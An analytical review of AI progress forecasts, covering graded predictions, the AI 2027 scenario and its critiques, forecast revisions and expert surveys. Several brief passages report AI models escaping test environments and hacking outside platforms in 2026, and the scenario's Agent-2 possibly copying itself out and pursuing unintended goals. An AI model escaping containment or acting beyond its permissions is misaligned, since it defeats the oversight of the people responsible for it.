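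Two other claims that Taylor marked false arguably came true late. The poster teortaxesTex expected a model at the level of OpenAI's o3 to fit in 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025, if the Chinese company DeepSeek had the computing power and the will. Taylor found that DeepSeek's V3.1 model scored below o3 and that V3.2 scored about the same but came out a quarter late. She compared only the models' ability, so counting the prediction as met late assumes that V3.2 also fits within the memory limit. Amodei's prediction about 90% of code has since come true at Anthropic, though not elsewhere. Including McLaughlin's, three of Taylor's nine overestimates came true within about a year of their deadlines, at least on one reading.

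Victor Taelin offered a bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he would have lost it. But OpenAI's formal proof is written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and a system that can produce such a proof very likely proves theorems as competently as Taelin does. By his definition, another company very likely had AGI by September 2026. His prediction still counts as missed because it was about his own company, but he was much closer to being right than the missed deadline suggests.

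Brundage's warning is harder to judge. He expected AI to become capable in 2025 of causing an incident with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor called this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. But he predicted a capability, so the lack of such an incident doesn't settle whether he was right. In 2026, AI models broke out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms, which makes his warning look early rather than wrong, though hacking a platform is far less serious than causing billions in damage.

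### Claims that failed

The X account @kimmonismus made the boldest claim about jobs, saying that Manus, an AI agent that went viral in early 2025, needed only six more months to "replace 50% of all white collar jobs". Amodei's warning that spring was much milder and covered only entry-level jobs. If the Manus claim had been right, tens of millions of Americans would have lost their jobs by the end of 2025, but no job losses on that scale occurred.

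The startup founder Siqi Chen wrote in November 2023 that in no more than three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant". Chen probably didn't mean this literally, but the three years have passed, and "a god" is wrong even as a figure of speech. AI now proves theorems that people could not, and more than a billion people use it, but the same systems still make mistakes that a careful office worker would catch.

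The two oldest claims in the table were wrong in nearly opposite ways about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In 2023 a LessWrong user called "the gears to ascension" expected the hard part of alignment to "hit us like a train" within a year, as early AGI made old research ideas suddenly work. John Pressman gave an 80% chance that within a year most people in the debate would regard the problem as solved or on its way there. Neither happened. In September 2026, Amodei was still asking companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Pressman's Brier score is 0.64. Only he and McLaughlin gave a probability for a claim that has since been settled, and their average score is 0.50. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25, and lower is better.

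@chatgpt21 expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. The high score that Taylor cites is 37.2%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Testingthewaters expected a small model that would match GPT-4 while constantly updating itself, so that it would never run out of room for new information. Taylor marked that prediction false too.

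### Claims that came true

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. People usually check such claims against METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person.

Schrittwieser's date was close to what the trend implied. Taylor also lists a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks of work (80 hours) around the start of 2028. Mid-2026 is 18 months earlier, or about 3.2 doublings, which implies a horizon of roughly 8.7 hours (80 / 2^3.2) at that point. Progress was already faster than that in 2025, when the horizon doubled about every 135 days, according to Greenblatt's *My AGI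 timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Schrittwieser's claim was met, though only for software and at a success rate he didn't specify.

Schrittwieser extended a measured trend by about a year. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that LessWrong's forecasters earned their reputation largely by extending exponential trends in this way, even when the result sounded like science fiction. She finds that their technical forecasts held up much better than their political and cultural ones. Her main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026. A LessWrong user counted 19 of 35 claims in it as totally correct (*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025)). The jobs claim missed by the most in the table, which fits Nardo's argument, but a single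 claim is weak evidence.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably "emerge in the next one year". The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that he was right. But mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, and people chose this one about 90 years ago, so one could reasonably rate the prediction only "partly met".

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, predicted that at least one AI company would *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have both since said that AGI is here. But Nvidia makes chips, and Brockman was giving his personal view, so OpenAI has not quite made the claim that Roose described. Roose also predicted that "the broader point", that people are losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence, would be true.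 Judging that part would require a definition of AGI, which neither Huang nor Brockman gave.

A few claims with deadlines around 2030 may already have come true. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, bet in 2025 that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely be good enough, leaving only the cost in question. According to *2023 in AI predictions*, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, gave a 50% chance in 2023 that a typical large language model of 2030 would beat the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego, on five theorems picked at random from a combinatorics journal. Today's best systems would probably pass that test, about four years early.

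### Claims due this month

Three claims in the table have a deadline of December 31, 2026. David Patterson's is the most confident in either collection. He wrote that there was "zero chance" that AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, would not arrive by then. Those jobs include nursing and roofing, so the claim is almost certain to fail, which would give him the worst possible Brier score.

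Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, made a narrower claim, that AI would "probably" do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and cheaper. This could be true even if nobody had lost a job, so employment figures can't refute it. But because he said "any job", a single counterexample would refute it. Software engineering is where AI agents are strongest, yet the firms that adopted them by early 2026 finished hardly more projects than before. That is hard to explain if an AI could already do the whole job for less.

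Taelin's second claim was that AGI was more likely than not in 2026. As Taylor quotes it, the claim doesn't include the definition of AGI that Taelin gave the first time. He was right if he still means a system that proves theorems as well as he does. If he now means AI that can do most mental work, whether he was right depends on the same dispute over definitions as Huang's announcement.

David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI, wrote in 2025, "The curve is steepening. ASI [artificial superintelligence] by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." His prediction has another year to come true. Because the event was still one or two years away, a scorer has to decide whether "confirmed" expresses certainty, like Patterson's "zero chance", or is internet slang for being fairly confident.

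### Older claims from outside the companies

Before the 2020s, the best-known dates came from futurists, and most of them were too far ahead to count as short-horizon claims. Ray Kurzweil is best known for his long-standing prediction that AI will reach human level in 2029. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also quotes his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as predicting that by 2019 computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test", meaning that people talking to them by text could not tell them from humans, and marks this false. But the quotation joins separate sentences with an ellipsis and fits badly with 2029, the date Kurzweil usually gives for the same test, so it is a weak basis for judging him.

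Kurzweil's forecast of AGI in 2029 has held up better than most. When he first made it, about thirty years ahead, many AI researchers thought the date absurdly early, but it is now later than several of the company heads' dates. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing in 2022 the predictions of Kurzweil and other futurists and finding them generally wrong in both outcome and reasoning. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the most important date, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

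Other predictions did worse. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Archive closes the entry as of 2010, although his range ran to 2020, but the takeoff had not happened by then either. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later studied how the brain works, wrote in 2005 that he would be surprised if truly intelligent machines took more than fifteen years, but they had not arrived by 2020. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the Archive counts this as false from 2023. Vinge also wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, so a generous scorer could give him until then.

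Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, gave a talk in 2006 called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*, and in 2014 he published a book with nearly the same title. The ten years ended in 2016 for the talk and 2024 for the book, and no singularity had happened by either date. This doesn't strictly prove him wrong, because both predictions depended on people trying hard enough.

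### What people did after missing

Taylor graded twelve claims about 2025, and only two come with an assessment by the person who made them. One is Taylor's own. The other is by Gallagher, who had expected developers to abandon the training algorithm Adam and said the outcome was "more mixed than I expected". Others may have admitted errors somewhere Taylor did not look, but such admissions seem to be uncommon.

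Taylor got one of her own predictions wrong. In 2023 she posed the puzzle of writing a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by mid-2025 but would probably fail on something similar that people find easy. In the comments on *2023 in AI predictions*, another participant, apparently Paul Christiano, put 70% on an AI solving a related grid puzzle by the end of 2024. Taylor wrote more puzzles, kept them private, and predicted that the best model would probably not solve four of the eight by then. She said that if she was wrong, she might conclude that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she would otherwise have thought. At the end of 2025 she marked her original claim false and wrote that she had underestimated language models, "especially from reasoning models".

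The first claim in the table also ended with an admission. "welp yep was wrong about when on that one", wrote a commenter who seems to be "the gears to ascension". The commenter now predicted one to four years, a range wide enough to be much harder to miss, and added that the takeoff looked gentler than expected. The commenter left the question to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

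In 2025, before his first date had passed, Taelin moved it by a year. He had offered to bet $100,000 on the first date but called the new one "more likely than not". He therefore lowered his confidence, whereas Musk, for example, went from "probably" to "for sure". But Taelin also dropped the definition that had made his first claim one of the easiest in the collection to check.

Some forecasters correct their predictions before the deadline, and a reader who checks only final outcomes would miss these corrections. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but they had not. He judged that progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, without the large jumps he had thought possible.

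People who expected too little have also had to correct themselves. In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. When he later reviewed the article, he found that his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a new web browser mostly with AI, and that nobody would be surprised. Soon afterwards, one engineer with one AI agent got the basic part that draws web pages working in three days. Willison kept the 2029 date but raised the standard to a browser built by a small team and good enough for ordinary users.

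It is reasonable to raise a standard after progress beats a forecast, as long as the forecaster records that the original forecast was too cautious. Otherwise, people who expect slow progress can change their standard as easily as Musk changes his dates. One commenter on the 2023 collection did acknowledge that his forecast had been too cautious. He had given a set of predictions a 50% chance of coming true by the end of 2024, and was "extremely surprised" when all of them came true by the end of 2023.

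A few forum users publish lists of predictions and later grade all of them, so they can't grade only the ones they choose to remember. In *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a LessWrong user sorted a year's forecasts into correct, incorrect and unclear. The correct ones included a popular app for generating music, an openly available model at GPT-4's level, and AI assistants still being unable to use a web browser unsupervised for more than 30 seconds. These were modest forecasts for the coming year, and none was about AGI. Another user, in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), gave himself a "probably D" for predicting that an AI-written post would become popular on LessWrong in 2022, and admitted that he hadn't looked very hard for one.

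## How has the AI 2027 scenario held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story, in which an American company fully automates its programming by March 2027 and has AI that surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. People took it seriously partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, had forecast AI well once before.

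### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he forecast the next five years, correctly predicting that models would reason in written steps, that developers would use more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model.

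Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, said of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and then listed the exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected chip restrictions in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. They took about 15 months when he had allowed roughly three and four years, so the delay ratios (actual time divided by predicted time) are about 0.4 and 0.3. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't come.

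Alexander was judging the overall picture, and he has an interest in his co-author's reputation. The claim-by-claim count of 19 correct out of 35 is less flattering, but it is still a good result for five years of specific claims, and at least two of the errors came from expecting slower AI progress than occurred. The essay stopped short of AGI. *AI 2027* is the sequel Kokotajlo had promised about 2027 and beyond.

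### What happens in the scenario

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and its AI systems, such as Agent-1. The scenario uses a multiplier to track how much these systems speed up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on training methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027.

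In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 estimates that these copies would equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research becomes only four times as fast, because each extra programmer helps less and AI still lags in choosing which experiments to run. AI catches up during the rest of 2027. The story then has two endings, one where the companies race ahead and one where they slow down.

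Many of the dates have now passed.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI assistants can order food or add up a budget, but few people use them | Met |
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs | Not met on time; the best score was 74.5% |
| June 2025 | A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | Met late, in October 2025 |
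| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Missed; the lead was 0–2 months |
| Early 2026 | AI starts to automate programming and makes research 50% faster | Partly met |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Met, with a gap of about four months |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research and builds a giant shared data center | Missed |
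| Mid-2026 | The leading company is secure against insiders and top criminal hackers | Missed |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others | Partly met |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder | Not yet due |
| End of 2027 | AI surpasses all humans at all tasks | Not yet due |

Most of these verdicts follow the authors' own assessments. The early 2026 prediction is only partly met because AI has automated much of the programming at companies like Anthropic, but nobody can reliably measure whether research there became 50% faster.

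### The most likely year and the median

The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though they thought the milestones would probably come later. These beliefs are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029.

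When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and the median of his co-author Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, was 2030. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means the authors saw about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, while a reader who took the title as a firm prediction would give it a 1, the worst possible score.

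Many readers took AI 2027 as a firm prediction for that year. The authors had mentioned their uncertainty in several places. But they did not add a note near the top of the page until November 2025, when they explained that 2027 was the year they had considered most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors were also much less sure of the details than of the dates. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that they wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as the timing and whether AI would end up with goals its makers did not intend. They then had to fill in specifics that each had a low probability. He put the chance of the particular goals they gave the AI at maybe 10% or 20%. The pace of progress is therefore a fairer test of the scenario than any single event in it.

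### The authors' grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation grew at roughly a third of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the top valuation reaches $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months to get there. AI 2027 also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but they rose only 2.5 points. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual result was 81%.

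OpenAI's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times 12) reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

METR's time horizon at the 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in AI 2027's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published on the AI 2027 website. The published curve rose too steeply in 2025 because of a coding error. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm.

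The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies. One of the authors explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the group had changed its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project concluded that it had overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025. By late 2025, AI was about as useful as the group had originally estimated for early 2025.

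The overall result depends on how one averages the 15 predictions, and a scorer could defend any of the results given here. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which the authors considered less important than what AI could do, so they averaged within each category first. This gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which they rounded to about 65%. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

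The authors' estimate had risen to about 75% by July, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the SWE-bench one, and this probably raised the average. They had also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, which probably lowered it because most of those were on pace. Their worst error was about how prominent AI would be to the public. The survey they used showed no change, although they thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier.

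At 65% of the scenario's pace, events take about 1.5 times as long. In the scenario, the takeoff (the period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates sharply) takes up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

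This calculation assumes that the pace of 2025 will hold for the rest of the scenario. AI 2027 warned that its forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than what came after, because until then it mainly extended straight lines on graphs. In its account of 2027, AI speeds up progress beyond those trends, and hardly anything that happened in 2025 tests that idea. It also said that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

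The largest miss in the AI 2027 story was its treatment of China. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the government starts to merge the country's AI research and steers most new chips to one site. In August its authors wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened. They also withdrew their claim about security, because AI companies could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. The scenario may have placed that danger too late. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped. Real models escaped and hacked in 2026, though nobody has reported that they tried to spread.

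### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the model behind the scenario's dates. The simpler of the model's two methods started from METR's finding that the best AI of early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. Lifland chose ten years, while another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, chose one and a half months.

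Much depended on the shape of the curve. The authors gave about 40% of the weight to a path on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time for all doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The doubling times add up to no more than 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, AI with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as AI with a horizon of 15 minutes, which is hard to believe.

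titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research went at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed, even though Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped research up by only 3% to 30% since then. And titotal drew two curves that fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. On one, the horizon becomes infinite by 2030, and on the other it is only a few months by then. With so few points, a model with six or more adjustable parameters can give almost any date.

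*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepted that the implausible past speeds came from a bug. The code had estimated the research multiplier halfway to a superhuman coder as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. It was meant to average only the part above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. Fixing this alone made the median date of a superhuman coder nine months later. With all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

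The AI 2027 forecasters kept the accelerating curve. They argued that growth must speed up at some point because an AI that is better than people at programming tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. They also said that anyone who assumes a shorter starting horizon should assume slower doubling too, which shifts the whole curve later. This answers the nanosecond objection, but only by requiring the forecaster to choose a second number that can't be determined from the data.

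titotal was also unhappy that the authors had shared the faulty website curve as though their model had produced it. They apologised, but noted that the curve was steeper in 2025 than their model's typical path. Had they used the model, the new results from METR would have looked like stronger support for a short timeline.

In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal demanded too close a fit with past data in several places. titotal was right about the errors, which had shifted the forecast date by more than two years. It is harder to decide whether the model deserves to be called "bad". The time horizon has since kept pace with the model's typical path, but over such a short period that path is hard to tell apart from the slower curves titotal drew.

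### How the authors' dates moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The new milestone, slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's definition of AGI is stricter than most, since it requires AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

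| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
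| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects his statements since 2018, when his median forecast for AGI was about 2070. His median dropped to 2030 in late 2020 and to 2027 in late 2022, and stayed there until early 2025. It then moved almost four years later within a year, before he moved it earlier again. In August 2026, both men's forecasts for the automation of programming were close to what they had been when *AI 2027* came out, although by then they were forecasting a slightly easier milestone.

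Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the change in April. METR had published an improved version of its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The authors gave some weight to Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and a little to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would automate AI research even sooner.

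In August they added two methods that don't rely on time horizons, one based on company revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also allows the doublings to speed up.

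The answer is sensitive to the first number. A METR study published in February found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who liked AI were less willing to take part. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from about 4, the figure that Anthropic's staff gave for themselves in the spring, gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's 2 is a reasonable compromise, but both of these starting values are defensible, and they give dates 20 months apart.

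Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The authors admitted that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was too certain and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

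Their forecasts still cover a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance that it would by April 2030. For Lifland, those dates were June 2027 and October 2070. In August they limited their forecasts to the case where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a company or a government slows work for safety, as Anthropic has begun to do, a late Automated Coder will not prove these forecasts wrong. The group published another revision in November.

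### The "2034" headlines

Posts by Kokotajlo's group put his median date for AGI at 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and at December 2030 in January 2026. These posts contradict *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), which reported in October that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January.

The confusion started with newspaper stories about the December model. The AI Futures Project listed the mistakes that month, naming the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among others. Reporters compared the group's old most likely year with a new date of a different kind, which made the change look larger than it was. They also attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using the settings of Lifland, who expects slower progress. The year 2034 probably comes from that default, though it may also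 have been a date for superintelligence, which the group expects some time after AGI.

The newspapers were right that, over the previous year, the group had come to expect slower AI progress. But that shift had reversed long before Voss repeated the figure. By October Kokotajlo had twice moved his dates earlier, and his median forecast for an Automated Coder was 13 months away.

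## Were people who expected slower progress more accurate?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had run at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Many forecasters who expected slower progress have been further off. Since 2021, superforecasters and most AI researchers have underestimated benchmark scores, company revenue and, above all, progress in mathematics. Their cautious forecasts about robots, jobs and economic growth have been more accurate, and people who doubted that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 were right by any demanding definition of AGI.

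### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

In 2016, Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and 352 replied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her co-authors acknowledged that these scientists might be poor forecasters, since a long study had found that political experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. But they noted that progress in fields like computer hardware had been quite regular, which researchers could use in their forecasts. They also noted that many of the tasks were predicted to be achieved within ten years, so the experts' reliability could soon be checked.

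Scott Alexander graded the survey answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). For each task, he compared the year AI first did it with the median year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing it. Six tasks came sooner than the median and six later, so he saw no consistent bias. The median for writing a high-school history essay was 2023, the year he thought AI first did it.

This result probably makes the respondents look like better forecasters than they were. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, and those 15 included all six tasks that AI achieved early. Ten years is a natural answer for someone with no particular date in mind, and respondents were also asked directly about 2026.

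Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, nearly all of them new. By the time Alexander graded it, AI had done nine tasks earlier than the new medians, and none later or on time. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding so soon. AI had already done some of the tasks when they answered. An AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median date for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and could do five more tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

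Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a comfortable number of years instead of estimating a date. If a hard-looking task always sounds six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between those two surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved back three years, halfway between not moving and moving the full six years. This habit did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 AI was only months from being able to do many of the medium-hard tasks.

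The 2016 answers also depended heavily on wording. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when every occupation would be automated, which is nearly the same question, the median was 2138. Most respondents had probably never thought the question through, so neither date is much evidence about AGI.

### A tournament for superforecasters and experts

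People with a record of accurate predictions might do better than researchers answering a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The participants, who included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, answered 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds.

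By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
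|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84, about the same as Paul Christiano's.

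Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters assumed that technology in general would change slowly, which was right for climate technology but wrong for language models.

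Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not convincingly better than extending the trend. The institute notes that the programs did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

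Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, ran contests in forecasting AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the superforecasters in these contests underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

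Another of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will get a Brier score of 0.98. Two heads of technology companies have already declared that AGI is here, so 1% looks risky, though the result depends on Bostrom's judgment alone.

### People who expected AGI soon

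People who believe in fast progress provide the opposite test. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who follow the AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. Half of them expected that the machines Grace's respondents had forecast for 2061 would exist by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

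| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
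| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
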